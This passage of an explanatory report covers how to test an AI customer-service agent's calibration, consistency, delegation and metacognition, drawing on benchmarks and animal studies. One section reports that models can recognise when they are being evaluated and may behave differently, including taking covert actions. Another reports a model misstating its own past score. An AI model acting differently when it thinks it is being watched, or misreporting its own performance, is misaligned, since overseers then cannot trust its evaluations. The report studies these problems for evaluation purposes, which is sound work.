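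Testing eight kinds of change on three measures each also means the company will make 24 comparisons. If it uses the usual one-in-twenty standard, about one will look significant by chance. It should repeat any surprising result on new questions before acting on it.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends extra runs where results vary or errors are expensive. It also recommends setting minimum acceptable results before the runs and reporting each measure separately, without a combined score.

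Testing one change at a time can miss failures that occur only when changes are combined. A system might cope with typing errors alone and a slow database alone, but fail when both occur together. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) tests combinations by crossing three levels of rewording with two levels of tool faults and running each combination twice, which takes 12 runs per task. The phone company could test combinations of the two or three changes that had the largest effects on their own.

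### Why contexts need separate scores

Suppose the system gives 100 answers about bills and 100 about contracts, all with 90% confidence. It gets all 100 right on bills and 80 right on contracts. Together, 180 of the 200 are right, so the system looks perfectly calibrated even though it is underconfident by ten percentage points on bills and overconfident by ten on contracts.

The pooled result also depends on the mix of questions. If a price rise leads more customers to ask about leaving, and contract questions grow to 80% of the total, accuracy at 90% confidence will fall to 84% even though the system has not changed.

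Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on two sets of tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on one set, but all the agents, including Claude, were overconfident on the other. Pooling Claude's results from the two sets would hide part of both errors.

Pooling can also make discrimination look better than it is. Suppose the system gives every answer about bills 90% confidence and gets 90 of 100 right, then gives every answer about contracts 60% confidence and gets 60 of 100 right. Its AUROC is 0.50 within each subject but 0.70 when the subjects are pooled, because answers about bills have higher confidence and are more often right. Staff can tell from the confidence scores that contracts are harder for the system, but not which answers about contracts to check. Measures that adjust for skill also need separate scores, because the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ varies by task too.

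### The decision policy in each context

The share of questions handed over can't show whether the decision policy has changed, because a system should hand over more questions when they are harder. The company has to fit the threshold rule from the previous section separately in each context. It runs the questions at several thresholds and fits this curve to the decisions:

P(answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × confidence − d × threshold))

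The system is equally likely to answer or hand over when the expression in the inner brackets is zero, which gives

T₅₀ = (b/d) × confidence + a/d

The scale is therefore b/d, which should again be 1, and the shift is a/d, which should again be 0. The company should also compare d, which measures how sharply the system switches from answering to handing over.

The analysis should fit the decision rule twice in each context, once using the system's stated confidence and once using confidence recalibrated for that context. Suppose the system follows its stated confidence exactly when working on contracts, but that confidence is ten percentage points too high. The first fit gives a shift of 0 and the second gives +10, which shows that the system applies the same policy to contracts as elsewhere and that the error is in its stated confidence.

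Now suppose the system is well calibrated in Polish, but both fits give a shift of −15. At 80% confidence, it hands a question over once the threshold passes 65%, so this time the policy has changed. If the company pooled equal numbers of similar questions about bills, about contracts and in Polish, the shifts of 0, +10 and −15 would average about −2, and the company would probably find nothing wrong.

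In each context, the company needs to ask questions that the system answers with a wide range of confidence. If the system gives 95% confidence for all its Polish answers, the company can't estimate the scale in Polish. The company should also keep the instructions the same across contexts, because wording alone can change a policy, as it did with Gemma.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

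Accuracy from a single run can't show whether a system always fails on the same questions or fails at random. The table compares two agents that are both right 60% of the time.

| | Always solves the same six tasks in ten | Solves every task 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Tasks solved at least once in five runs | 60% | 99% |
| Tasks solved in all five runs | 60% | 8% |
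| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |

If a developer reports the share of tasks solved at least once, the second agent will look much better, although a customer gets only one attempt. The first agent is easier to manage because the company can find the tasks it fails on and give them to staff.

Outcome consistency is Rabanser and colleagues' measure of whether an agent gets the same result each time. If an agent solves a task in a share p of its runs, its consistency on that task is

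(2p − 1)²

Four successes in five runs give (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, and three give 0.04. Five successes and five failures both give 1, so the measure means little unless the reader also knows the accuracy. The researchers average it over all tasks.

This measure is too high when the number of runs is small. An agent that solves each task with probability p will score 4p(1 − p)/K too high on average in K runs, because chance alone makes some tasks look consistent. The second agent in the table would score about 0.23 in five runs instead of 0.04. The company can still compare systems tested with the same number of runs, but it can't compare a score from five runs with a score from twenty.

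To estimate how often an agent would succeed k times in a row, a tester can count how many groups of k runs contain only successes. If c of n runs succeeded, the share of such groups is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs. Only one of the 45 possible groups of eight contains no failure, so the estimate is 2.2%. Every group contains at least one success, so the estimate for succeeding at least once is 100%.

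Raising 0.8 to the eighth power gives 17% instead. The first method is right on average over many tasks, but neither is much use for one task with ten runs. An agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs could have a true success rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%, so its chance of eight successes in a row could be anywhere from below 1% to about 80%.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent always, sometimes or never solves. To compare two settings, it counts the successes on each task in both and tests the differences. This can detect an improvement from one success to two on many tasks, even if the agent still solves none of them every time.

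### Fifteen models on two sets of tasks

Rabanser and colleagues used these ideas to test 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents worked on the 165 questions in GAIA, which require searching the web, reading files or running code. They also worked on the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that remained after tasks with errors were removed.

Each agent attempted every task five times. Where possible, the researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness in token selection, to zero. In one condition, GPT-4o reworded each task five times in the style of hurried users, with typing errors and abbreviations. In another, each tool call had a 20% chance of a fault, such as a timeout or a server error. In a third, the researchers changed data formats, for example from "14:00" to "2:00 PM", and renamed fields in the tools. After finishing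 a task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

The researchers measured robustness by dividing accuracy under the changed conditions by baseline accuracy and capping the result at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. This ratio can hide large changes in which tasks are solved, because an agent that fails ten tasks it used to solve and solves ten it used to fail still scores 1.

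Overall reliability was the average of a consistency score, a robustness score and one minus the Brier score. The consistency score also covered the actions an agent took and the resources it used. The researchers reported rule-breaking and its severity separately, because an average can hide a rare disaster.

Over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability rose only slightly, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. The small gain is more striking because the Brier score rewards accuracy, so better accuracy should have raised overall reliability even if nothing else improved.

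The parts changed at different rates:

- Outcome consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Agents chose similar kinds of action in each run but took them in different orders.
- Calibration improved clearly in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Even so, all the agents were overconfident on τ-bench.
- Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones.
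- Rewording still lowered many models' accuracy. Most of the leading models coped with it on τ-bench, but several had pronounced drops on GAIA.
- Tool faults and changes of format had little effect on most models.

The τ-bench results on discrimination matter most to the phone company, because that benchmark also simulates customer service. Despite the improvement, most models were no more accurate on their most confident answers than on answers chosen at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. A small benefit would be hard to detect with 26 tasks, but a company shouldn't assume that staff can use an agent's confidence to decide which cases to check.

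The amount of freedom a task allows may explain the rewording result. An airline agent has a short list of valid actions, so it often chooses the same one even if it slightly misreads the request. After a similar misreading, an agent searching the web can start down a different path and move further from the answer with every step. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it.

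Some of the drop may also come from faulty rewordings. The procedure told GPT-4o to keep all the information, but the only automatic length check removed versions shorter than ten characters. In a published example from a stronger setting, the rewording changed a customer's "3 checked bags" to "a few bags with me". It still gave the total as three, but the agent no longer knew that the bags were to be checked. The phone company should have staff read every rewording.

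The good results on tool faults show little about how agents behave during a long outage, such as a database being down for an hour, because the program that injected the faults also retried the failed calls. The three attempts had a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. A fault outlasted all three with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 0.105, so only about 2% of calls failed permanently. An agent that made 20 calls had roughly a one-in-three chance of encountering such a failure.

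Rabanser and colleagues also acknowledge that they used only two sets of tasks, with one set of supporting software for each, and that a language model judged whether agents had broken rules. They add that a temperature of zero may make agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

### The objection that capability is enough

Rabanser and colleagues argue that greater accuracy guarantees reliability only when accuracy is perfect. A model that is always right can report 100% confidence and be perfectly calibrated. They say current models are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and they expect researchers to keep writing harder tests. Two models with the same imperfect accuracy can fail in very different ways, like the two agents in the table above.

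The objection is partly right even below 100%, because higher accuracy leaves less room for inconsistency. Outcome consistency can be as low as 0.04 at 60% accuracy, but no lower than 0.81 at 95%. But an agent that succeeds on every task 95% of the time will still fail at least once on 23% of tasks if it runs each one five times. Its errors could also all concern one kind of contract, or it could report 99% confidence when it is wrong. Accuracy alone would reveal neither problem, so separate tests remain worthwhile for any system that still makes serious errors.

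A second objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. Someone who asks for ideas for an advertisement wants different ideas each time. Rabanser and colleagues agree, and suggest leaving out or reweighting measures that don't suit the use. The phone company does need consistent outcomes, since two customers with the same contract should get the same answer about the fee.

### Checks that need no answer key

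Staff have to grade answers to measure a system's accuracy, but comparing its estimates can reveal some errors without grading. Suppose the company asks, in separate conversations, how likely it is that a customer's number will move to another network within two days and within five. The system estimates 70% and 60%. Every move completed within two days is also completed within five, so the first probability can't be higher than the second. At least one estimate must be wrong by five percentage points or more.

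The same check works for quantities. An estimate of how many customers in London have a certain contract can't exceed an estimate for the whole country. The probabilities of mutually exclusive answers can't add up to more than 100%. Each question must be asked in a separate conversation, or the system may adjust its second estimate to fit the first.

These checks can find faults, but passing them doesn't show that a system is accurate. For example, a system passes if it gives a 90% chance that a move will take at most two days and a 95% chance that it will take at most five, even if most moves take a week.

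Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, propose three measures that also need no correct answers. Robustness means that confidence stays the same when the prompt changes but the answer doesn't. Stability means that answers with the same meaning get the same confidence. Sensitivity means that answers with different meanings get different confidence. Their robustness score is

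1 − average standard deviation of confidence across prompts

If an answer gets 78%, 80% and 82% after three prompts, the standard deviation is about 0.016 and the score is 0.98.

A simulation shows why calibration and discrimination don't cover this. The simulated method bases its confidence on each question's true difficulty and ignores the answer. It has a calibration error of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, yet it assigns the same confidence to right and wrong answers to the same question.

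Xia and colleagues then tested ten ways of measuring confidence in 11 models, including GPT-4o, on four sets of factual questions. Most methods were robust and stable but not sensitive. On science questions, verbal confidence scored 0.99 for robustness, 1.00 for stability and only 0.03 for sensitivity. P(True) scored 0.95, 0.97 and 0.18.

Suppose the phone company's system answers "£40" in seven of ten runs and "no fee" in the other three. If its results resembled those for verbal confidence, it might report about 90% confidence in each answer, though they can't both be right. High robustness is then a poor reason to trust a confidence measure, because a system that always reports 90% confidence is perfectly robust.

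Low sensitivity isn't always a fault, because two different answers that are equally likely to be right should get equal confidence. The measure is most useful for finding systems whose confidence hardly ever depends on the answer.

### How wording changes confidence

Xia and colleagues' high robustness scores seem to conflict with findings that confidence is fragile. Part of the explanation is that the scores depend on which part of the prompt was reworded. When the researchers kept each question fixed and reworded the instruction to answer it, for example from "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question", the robustness score for verbal confidence was 0.986. When they reworded the request for confidence instead, the score was 0.913, an average standard deviation of almost nine percentage points.

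Larger changes to the request have larger effects, at least in small models. Ghosh and colleagues found a correlation of 0.13 between numbers and phrases, far below the 0.60 they had decided in advance would count as stable. *Look It Up* (2025) found correlations between 0.84 and 0.88 when it asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 100 questions using two wordings of the request. But both wordings asked for a number between 0 and 1, so the change was small. A correlation also can't detect a uniform shift. If the second wording had raised every confidence by ten percentage points, the correlation would have been perfect, but a cut-off chosen under the first wording would no longer have worked.

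Tone can cause such a shift. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that short remarks placed before the questions raised stated confidence in three models with seven or eight billion parameters, whether the remarks were critical, approving or irrelevant. A system could therefore sound more confident with an angry or a grateful customer than it did in testing.

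A comparison designed to test something else can also unintentionally include a change of wording. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared models' confidence in their own answers with their confidence in a user's answers, but one prompt asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer". The difference they found could be partly due to this change in wording.

Models may pick up these habits from their training text. Xia's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Identifying Influences on Language Model Trustworthiness*, traces stated confidence to influential training examples and suggests that models learn general phrases of certainty more than they learn when certainty is justified. If so, changes in tone or format could easily shift stated confidence without any change in the evidence.

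The phone company can keep its own request for confidence the same, but it can't control what customers write, so most of the rewordings it tests should be of customers' messages.

Calibration can also change as a conversation continues. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) sent models randomly chosen follow-up messages until they changed their answers. From the first reply to the second, average calibration error rose by 10.1% for Llama 3.1 8B, 9.6% for Qwen2.5 7B and 2.9% for Gemma 2 9B.

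Newer models don't all drift in the same direction. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) found that confidence over five turns fell significantly in Claude Sonnet 4.6, showed no significant change in GPT-5.2 and stayed almost level in Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the paper had predicted a rise. Calibration error still rose significantly in two of the three. A company has to measure calibration at the conversation lengths its customers reach, because subtracting a fixed amount of confidence per message won't correct for these differences.

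### The test as a context

A test is itself a context, and a system may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. The phone company's customers don't send neat single questions or ask for a probability from 0 to 100.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, showed them to each model, and asked up to five questions about each record, such as whether it came from an evaluation. They used the share of "evaluation" replies as the score. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model in each of the three companies' families had the highest AUROC in that family.

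Li and colleagues found two biases in such measurements. Records written by some models look more like real use to every judge, and which model wrote a record accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores. Using questions chosen to suit one model can lead to underestimating another's AUROC by up to 0.08. They therefore chose questions separately for each model and developed a partial correction for the writer. The range of 0.76 to 0.89 is from before that correction.

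Another difference between the two sets may have made the task easier. About 76% of the tests were chats, compared with 56% of the records of real use, and the rest were the work of agents. A judge that called every chat a test and everything else real use would have an AUROC of about 0.60. The models scored well above this, but they could have achieved some of their success without noticing anything subtle.

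The researchers treat their result as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so without a hint. This assumes models answer honestly, which the researchers did not check.

Models seldom mention that they are being tested unless prompted to. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), 11 of 15 models treated the task as a test in fewer than 5% of their written reasoning traces in every condition. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that leading models very rarely mentioned being tested, but noted that a model may recognise a test without writing so. The lack of any mention is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't noticed the test.

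*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews conflicting results on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. Schoen and colleagues added or removed reasoning about being tested and found that this changed how often a model took covert actions. Knecht and colleagues made a similar change in open reasoning models and found at most small effects on their answers. Aranguri and Bloom found that models often behaved more safely when they mentioned a test, but the same features of a prompt might cause both the mention and the safer behaviour.

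The studies may conflict because they measured different abilities. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Nayan and colleagues in which recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it varied independently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reaches a similar view from eight experiments on 37 open models and concludes that a safety claim can mislead unless it specifies which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

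If a system recognises a test and acts on it, a good result supports only the claim that the system behaves well when it appears to be under test. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. A system has less reason to behave differently when the test is whether it knows the fee for leaving early, but it could still treat the question as an exam and guess more, or become more cautious because someone seems to be checking.

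The phone company can look for this by comparing the test with real use. Suppose the system hands over 30% of 200 test questions but only 18% of 200 real ones of the same kinds. The difference of 12 percentage points is almost three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The real questions might be easier, which the company can check by putting the same 200 questions through the test, with its neat format and its request for a probability. If the system now hands over about 30% of them, the test format is changing the system's decisions, and the company should use the handover rate from real use to plan how many staff it needs.

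## Which observable behaviours can stand in for understanding

The phone company can't easily establish that its system understands contracts, so it needs a substitute that it can observe now, some behaviour that gives it reason to expect sensible answers about contracts it hasn't written yet. Candidates include handing over the right questions and looking up a clause before answering.

### What a substitute has to do

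A behaviour is a useful substitute for understanding if it predicts performance on new cases. Suppose the company compares how well five versions of its system hand over the billing questions they would get wrong. That behaviour is worth measuring only if the versions that do it best also make the fewest errors on questions about roaming.

A behaviour can stand in for understanding only if surface cues don't explain it. A surface cue is a feature of the question, such as its length or topic, that a system can react to without estimating its own chance of being right. A system that hands over every long question will catch some errors if longer questions tend to be harder, but it will fail to hand over a short, tricky one. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) found this fault in tests that ask models to classify their own internal states. The correct labels were largely predictable from the input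 alone, and once the researchers broke that link, the models did no better than baseline.

The test must also penalise wrong choices. A system can add "I could be mistaken" to every reply without losing anything, so the phrase is uninformative, but if it hands over every question, it loses all the points it could have earned by answering. The test works even if the system is indifferent to points, because no fixed habit can score well.

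Finally, the developer should not have trained the system to produce the behaviour. Students who practise last year's exam questions may do well on them without knowing the subject, and training can have the same effect on a model.

### Animals that skip a test or bet on it

Psychologists who study animals have tried to meet similar conditions for decades. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* lists Hampton's four requirements for such experiments. The animal needs a main task that the experimenter can score, and the animal's performance has to vary. It also needs a second response, such as skipping, and using that response has to improve its results on the main task.

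*The Cognitive Architecture of Uncertainty* (Smith, Jackson and Church, 2019) describes the experiment that started this research in 1995. A dolphin called Natua heard a tone and gave one response if it was 2,100 Hz and another if it was lower. A third response skipped the trial and brought an easy one next. Natua could no longer tell the tones apart at about 2,080 Hz, and he skipped most often at about 2,085 Hz. On some trials he also swam slowly or waggled his head. Observers who didn't know the pitch rated this hesitation as greatest for the tones he tended to skip.

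Other experiments use bets. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* describes one by Kornell, Son and Terrace, in which monkeys saw six pictures and then picked out one of them from a set of nine. After choosing, a monkey touched one of two icons. The first gave a large reward if the choice was right and nothing if it was wrong, while the second always gave a small reward. The monkeys chose the risky icon more often after right answers than after wrong ones. Betting has an advantage over skipping because the animal answers every question, so the experimenter can score even the answers the animal was unsure about.

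### Whether learned responses explain the results

Critics proposed a simpler explanation. Natua often made errors when he heard a tone of 2,085 Hz, so the tone rarely brought a reward. An animal can learn to avoid such a tone, like anything else that turns out badly, without any sense of doubt. They built mathematical models that store a strength for each response to each stimulus and update it after every reward or error. In these models, the animal skips when both of the main responses to a stimulus have become weak.

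The explanation is most convincing when skipping a trial itself earns a reward. Smith, Beran and colleagues confirmed this with their own models in *The comparative study of metacognition*. Researchers therefore tried to remove the rewards that could teach avoidance. In *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals*, monkeys completed whole blocks of trials before getting any feedback, and the feedback came in a different order from the trials. The monkeys still declined the hardest trials. Le Pelley (2012) argued in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?* that simple reinforcement learning could still explain their behaviour.

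Other controls are harder to explain away. Hampton's monkeys declined more tests when they had seen nothing to remember, and a long delay can't explain this because Hampton kept the delay the same. Monkeys also bet sensibly when they had to bet before seeing the test, so no particular question could have put them off. In *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection*, monkeys staked time on their answers. Their answering speed predicted how much time they staked only when researchers disrupted part of the prefrontal cortex, which suggests that the monkeys normally relied on something less visible than speed.

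*Metacognition in nonhuman primates* reports a consensus that simple associative learning can't fully explain the results. But monkeys do use surface cues. In one experiment in the review, the pictures' contrast changed the monkeys' confidence but not their accuracy.

Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, accept that the animals make flexible decisions, but deny that the animals think about their own minds when making them. They think a monkey facing a hard choice is judging risk in the world. It foresees a probable error and a dull wait, so it finds skipping more attractive. As evidence, they cite capuchin monkeys, which seldom skipped when a blind guess would succeed half the time, but began to skip sensibly when six options cut that chance to below 20%.

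Carruthers and Williams also cite an experiment in which people did both a skipping task modelled on the animal ones and an ordinary confidence-rating task. Their performance on the two tasks was almost uncorrelated. If both tasks drew on the same self-knowledge, people who did well on one should have tended to do well on the other. Carruthers and Williams concede that there could instead be two separate kinds of metacognition, though they see little reason to think so.

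These two objections matter to the phone company in different ways. If its system hands over roaming questions only because they went badly in training, it will have no learned reaction to a new kind of contract and may answer every question about it, so the company has to rule this out. But if the system estimates risk well on new questions, the company can use that estimate whether or not it counts as knowledge of the system's own mind. The near-zero correlation in people is also a reason not to assume that a system that states its confidence well will hand over the right questions.

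Voudouris, Voudouris and Cheke (2025), in *Using Tools From Animal Psychology to Measure Metacognition in Artificial Intelligence*, tested two kinds of AI system: agents trained by reinforcement learning and models that process images and text. The systems had to tell apart two stimuli that varied in similarity, and could decline to choose. The researchers found only limited evidence that uncertainty influenced the systems' decisions.

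### The Delegate Game

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted these methods to language models from early 2024 to August 2025. In the Delegate Game, a model sees a question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate. Its goal is for the team to get as many questions right as possible. Before the game, the prompt shows 50 earlier questions, the model's own answers, and whether the teammate got each question right. The teammate is fictitious, so Ackerman can set its accuracy.

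The teammate's accuracy implicitly sets the game's decision threshold. If the teammate is right 60% of the time, the model should answer when its own chance of being right is above 60% and otherwise delegate. The model never has to report its confidence, and it loses points for answering questions wrongly and for delegating questions it would have got right.

Ackerman used 447 graduate-level science questions and 500 obscure factual ones. Each set came in two versions, one with four options and one that required a short written answer. Each model first answered every question without a teammate, so Ackerman knew which ones it could get right. If a model used its confidence, it should later have kept those questions and delegated the others.

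It could also have done so by reacting to surface cues, so Ackerman measured the link with a partial correlation, which removes what other variables can explain. The controls included subject and human-rated difficulty for the science questions, and topic and answer type for the factual questions. Ackerman also controlled for each question's length and its share of non-letter characters. For models that returned token probabilities, Ackerman also controlled for the model's own guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer.

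Many models still showed a significant correlation between getting a question right at first and keeping it in the game. The correlations were weak, and the highest for any of 17 models on any of the four question sets was 0.3. Ignoring the controls, if a model got half of the questions right and kept half of all the questions, a correlation of 0.3 would mean that it kept 65% of the questions it could answer and 35% of those it couldn't. Few models showed an effect on all four sets. Newer models generally did better, and the type of question and the answer format made no significant difference.

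Right and wrong answers are a crude measure of confidence because a model can guess correctly or be confidently wrong. For the multiple-choice questions, Ackerman also used the entropy of the model's probabilities for the options, which is low when one option has most of the probability. Models tended to keep questions with low entropy, and the partial correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. This measure shows whether a model acts on its uncertainty, even when that uncertainty predicts its errors poorly.

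Surface cues often predicted delegation at least as well as confidence did. The models sometimes used these cues badly. Nearly 30% of the features that significantly predicted delegation were features of questions on which the model was more accurate than average. For instance, several models delegated factual questions more often when the answers were numerical, although they were better than average at those.

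Ackerman tried simpler designs to see if the teammate was necessary. When models could only answer or pass, gaining a point for a right answer and losing one for an error, the results were broadly similar, but the models' decisions followed the estimated difficulty of questions for people more closely than in the Delegate Game. When asked directly how confident they were, the models gave ratings that depended more on surface cues and, in most cases, less on entropy. The effect became smaller but usually remained when models had to decide whether to delegate before they could write an answer, so it probably doesn't come only from possible answers competing with the option to delegate.

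### How reluctance hides a good signal

Almost all the models delegated more often to a better teammate, but some were very reluctant to delegate even to one with a perfect record. Ackerman thinks this reluctance may explain GPT-5's weak results. OpenAI's models tended strongly to answer questions themselves, while xAI's Grok 3 delegated too much, so the companies' training probably affects how readily a model delegates.

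An extreme case shows how much this can distort the test. Suppose a model can answer 50 of 100 questions, and its confidence perfectly separates these from the other 50. Its teammate is right 60% of the time. If the model delegates all 50 questions it can't answer, the team gets 80 right, and the correlation between the model being right and choosing to answer is 1. If the model is reluctant to delegate and hands over only the five questions it is least sure of, the team gets 53 right, fewer than the 60 the teammate would get alone. The correlation falls to 0.23, although the model's confidence still separates the two groups perfectly.

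A tester can recover the signal by ranking the questions by the probability the model gives to delegating. In the example, every question the model can't answer would still rank above every question it can, so AUROC would be 1 despite the model's reluctance to delegate. If the provider doesn't return probabilities, the tester can make delegation more attractive until the model delegates about half of the questions. *When does metacognition evolve in the opt-out paradigm?* (Watson, 2024) similarly treats bias and metacognition as separate traits in a model of how animals might have evolved to skip tests.

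Reluctance can't explain all the poor results. When the models chose to answer a question, their answer differed from their first one nearly 30% of the time, so their confidence may have changed too. Ackerman also let Claude Opus 4.1 explain its choices. Opus tracked its teammate's record fairly well but made up its own. It put its own score at 22% in one reply and 64% in others. Once, it recalled 64% as its share of wrong answers and concluded that the two players were equally good.

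A model with a useful signal, little bias and a correct view of its teammate should help the team do better than either player would alone. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed this, with gains of 5.4 percentage points on the multiple-choice science questions and 8.6 on the written factual ones. Most of the models fell well short. The team's gain is probably the most useful number for a company, because it shows whether dividing questions between the system and staff works better than giving them all to one or the other.

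### The Second Chance Game

Ackerman's other game tests whether a model can predict its own answer. The model is given a question it has answered before, but not the answer it gave. It is told that the answer was wrong, which may or may not be true, and has to choose a different one. To do this reliably, it has to predict its earlier answer and avoid it.

Models sometimes change their answers for no good reason, so Ackerman also ran the game with neutral wording. The model read that its response "was lost in transmission" and that it should choose again. The score is

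(change rate in the game − change rate with neutral wording) / (1 − change rate with neutral wording)

If a model changes 15% of its answers after the neutral message and 49% after learning that it was wrong, its score is (0.49 − 0.15)/(1 − 0.15), or 0.4. A perfect player scores 1. The best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

Even a raised score can come from cruder strategies, such as choosing at random, picking an implausible option or answering more noisily. Every model with a raised score beat chance on the questions it had first got wrong, which random choice would not achieve. Most models that changed an answer tended to move to their second-ranked option, which counts against the implausible-option strategy. Several models did spread their probability more widely in the game, so noise may explain some of the raised scores. Ackerman could run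 the full set of checks only on models that returned token probabilities. Of these, only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had results that none of the cruder strategies could explain on either question set.

Another possible explanation is that the model avoids whichever answer would look most obvious to anyone, without predicting its own answer. A tester could check this with questions that two models had answered differently. A model that predicts itself should avoid its own earlier answer more often than it avoids the other model's.

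The models changed their answers more often when they had been less sure at first, which is puzzling. If they were predicting their own answers as a person would, they should have found it easiest to avoid the ones they were surest of, because those are the easiest to predict. Ackerman concludes that the models, at the least, simulate their own answers differently from people. Different models did best on each of the two games, so doing well on one is weak evidence about performance on the other.

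### Looking something up before answering

A system that notices what it doesn't know should look for the missing information. In the tubes task, an experimenter hides food in one of several tubes, either in view of the animal or behind a screen. Apes bend down and look through the tubes more often when they haven't seen where the food went. They might just be searching until they spot food, so experimenters made looking harder. According to *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, great apes then cut out most of the unnecessary looks but kept the necessary ones. Capuchins looked less in both cases, and in another experiment they looked into transparent tubes unnecessarily.

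The phone company can copy this design. For half of its questions, it puts the relevant clause in the prompt. For the other half, the system has to search the contract database, and each search costs £1. If a search always settles the question and an error costs £20, searching is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × £20 > £1

so the system should search whenever its chance p of being right without one is below 95%. A system that searches every time will get the answers right but waste money on the questions for which it already has the clause. The company should charge for searches in the scoring, or it won't be able to tell a careful system from one with a fixed habit.

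The evidence on language models is thin. Liu and colleagues report that models are poor at dividing limited effort between problems, including deciding when to keep searching and when to move on. They also describe a study in which a separate program, trained on a model's internal signals, improved decisions about when to use tools, which suggests the model had useful information it didn't use by itself. Searching also depends on confidence, so an overconfident system can fail this test for the same reason it fails to hand over questions.

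### Changing an answer when the evidence changes

Probability theory gives an exact standard for how far new evidence should change a belief:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false. Suppose a phone company's AI system gives a 70% probability that a customer can leave without paying a fee, so the odds are 7 to 3. New information then shows that she changed her contract last month, which is four times as common among customers who owe a fee. The likelihood ratio is 1/4, so the odds become 7 to 12 and the system's confidence should fall to 37%. If she instead only writes "Are you sure?", the ratio is close to 1 and the system's confidence should hardly change.

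The main rival explanation is that the system changes its answer in response to pressure. The company can test this by varying the strength of the evidence and the tone of the message independently. The system should change its answer for a polite customer who quotes the right clause, but not for an angry one who says her friend left for free.

In an experiment described in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, chimpanzees chose between two boxes and then saw the contents through lenses that made the smaller reward look bigger. When this second view conflicted with their choice, they looked again from above before deciding, as five-year-old children did. When a partner pointed to the other box, the children checked again but the chimpanzees ignored the pointing. An animal or an AI system may therefore respond well to one source of evidence and badly to another.

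Language models have done poorly at this in debates. Liu and colleagues summarise work by Prasad and Nguyen, who had models argue against each other and report how confident they were of winning. The models began overconfident and became more certain as the debate went on. Opponents often both reported high confidence, though only one could win. Liu and colleagues also cite Cash and colleagues, who found that models, unlike people, struggle to adjust their confidence after seeing how they did on a task. Debating may encourage a model to sound certain, so the company would have to test whether these results carry over to conversations where a customer corrects a date.

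### Using a concept and coping with altered problems

The models with potemkin understanding showed that explaining a concept is poor evidence of being able to use it. The company should therefore ask its system to apply the rule about leaving early, and it can control for surface cues by writing the questions in pairs. Both customers in a pair are moving abroad, have the same plan and use nearly the same words, but one has a month left in her minimum term and the other finished hers a month ago. The system gets credit only if it answers both questions correctly. A system that answers "you owe a fee" whenever a customer mentions moving abroad would get half of the questions right but none of the pairs. A system that guesses at random would get a quarter of the pairs right on average.

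Altered problems test whether a system's method still works when details change. The company might edit clause 12 so that the fee ends after 18 months instead of 24, then ask the old questions again. If the system has memorised its answers, it will repeat them. The company also needs edits that don't affect the answer, such as a new customer name, because a system may become erratic whenever the text looks unfamiliar. It should also give the altered questions to a few staff. If staff also find them harder than the originals, a drop in the system's score is weaker evidence of memorisation.

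Liu and colleagues describe MetaMedQA, a test that changes medical exam questions by inventing diseases, damaging the question or altering the possible answers, then checks whether a model notices. They count its results among those suggesting that models don't recognise the limits of their knowledge, though they call the overall evidence mixed. They also mention a stricter proposal by Fleig-Goldstein, in which the tester changes the rules of a task so that the old strategy stops working, then looks for signs that the system has changed strategy. A system that still scores well only by using its old strategy would not pass.

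### The candidates compared

| Behaviour | What a pass supports | Main rival explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping, handing over or delegating | The system acts on some estimate of its chance of being right | It avoids questions that look hard | Adjust for length, topic and rated difficulty |
| Betting on an answer already given | Its confidence reflects that particular answer | It bets low whenever its reasoning was long | Compare bets on answers with reasoning of similar length |
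| Avoiding its own earlier answer | It can predict what it would say | It chooses at random or avoids the obvious answer | Use a neutral message, check for second choices and compare with another model's answers |
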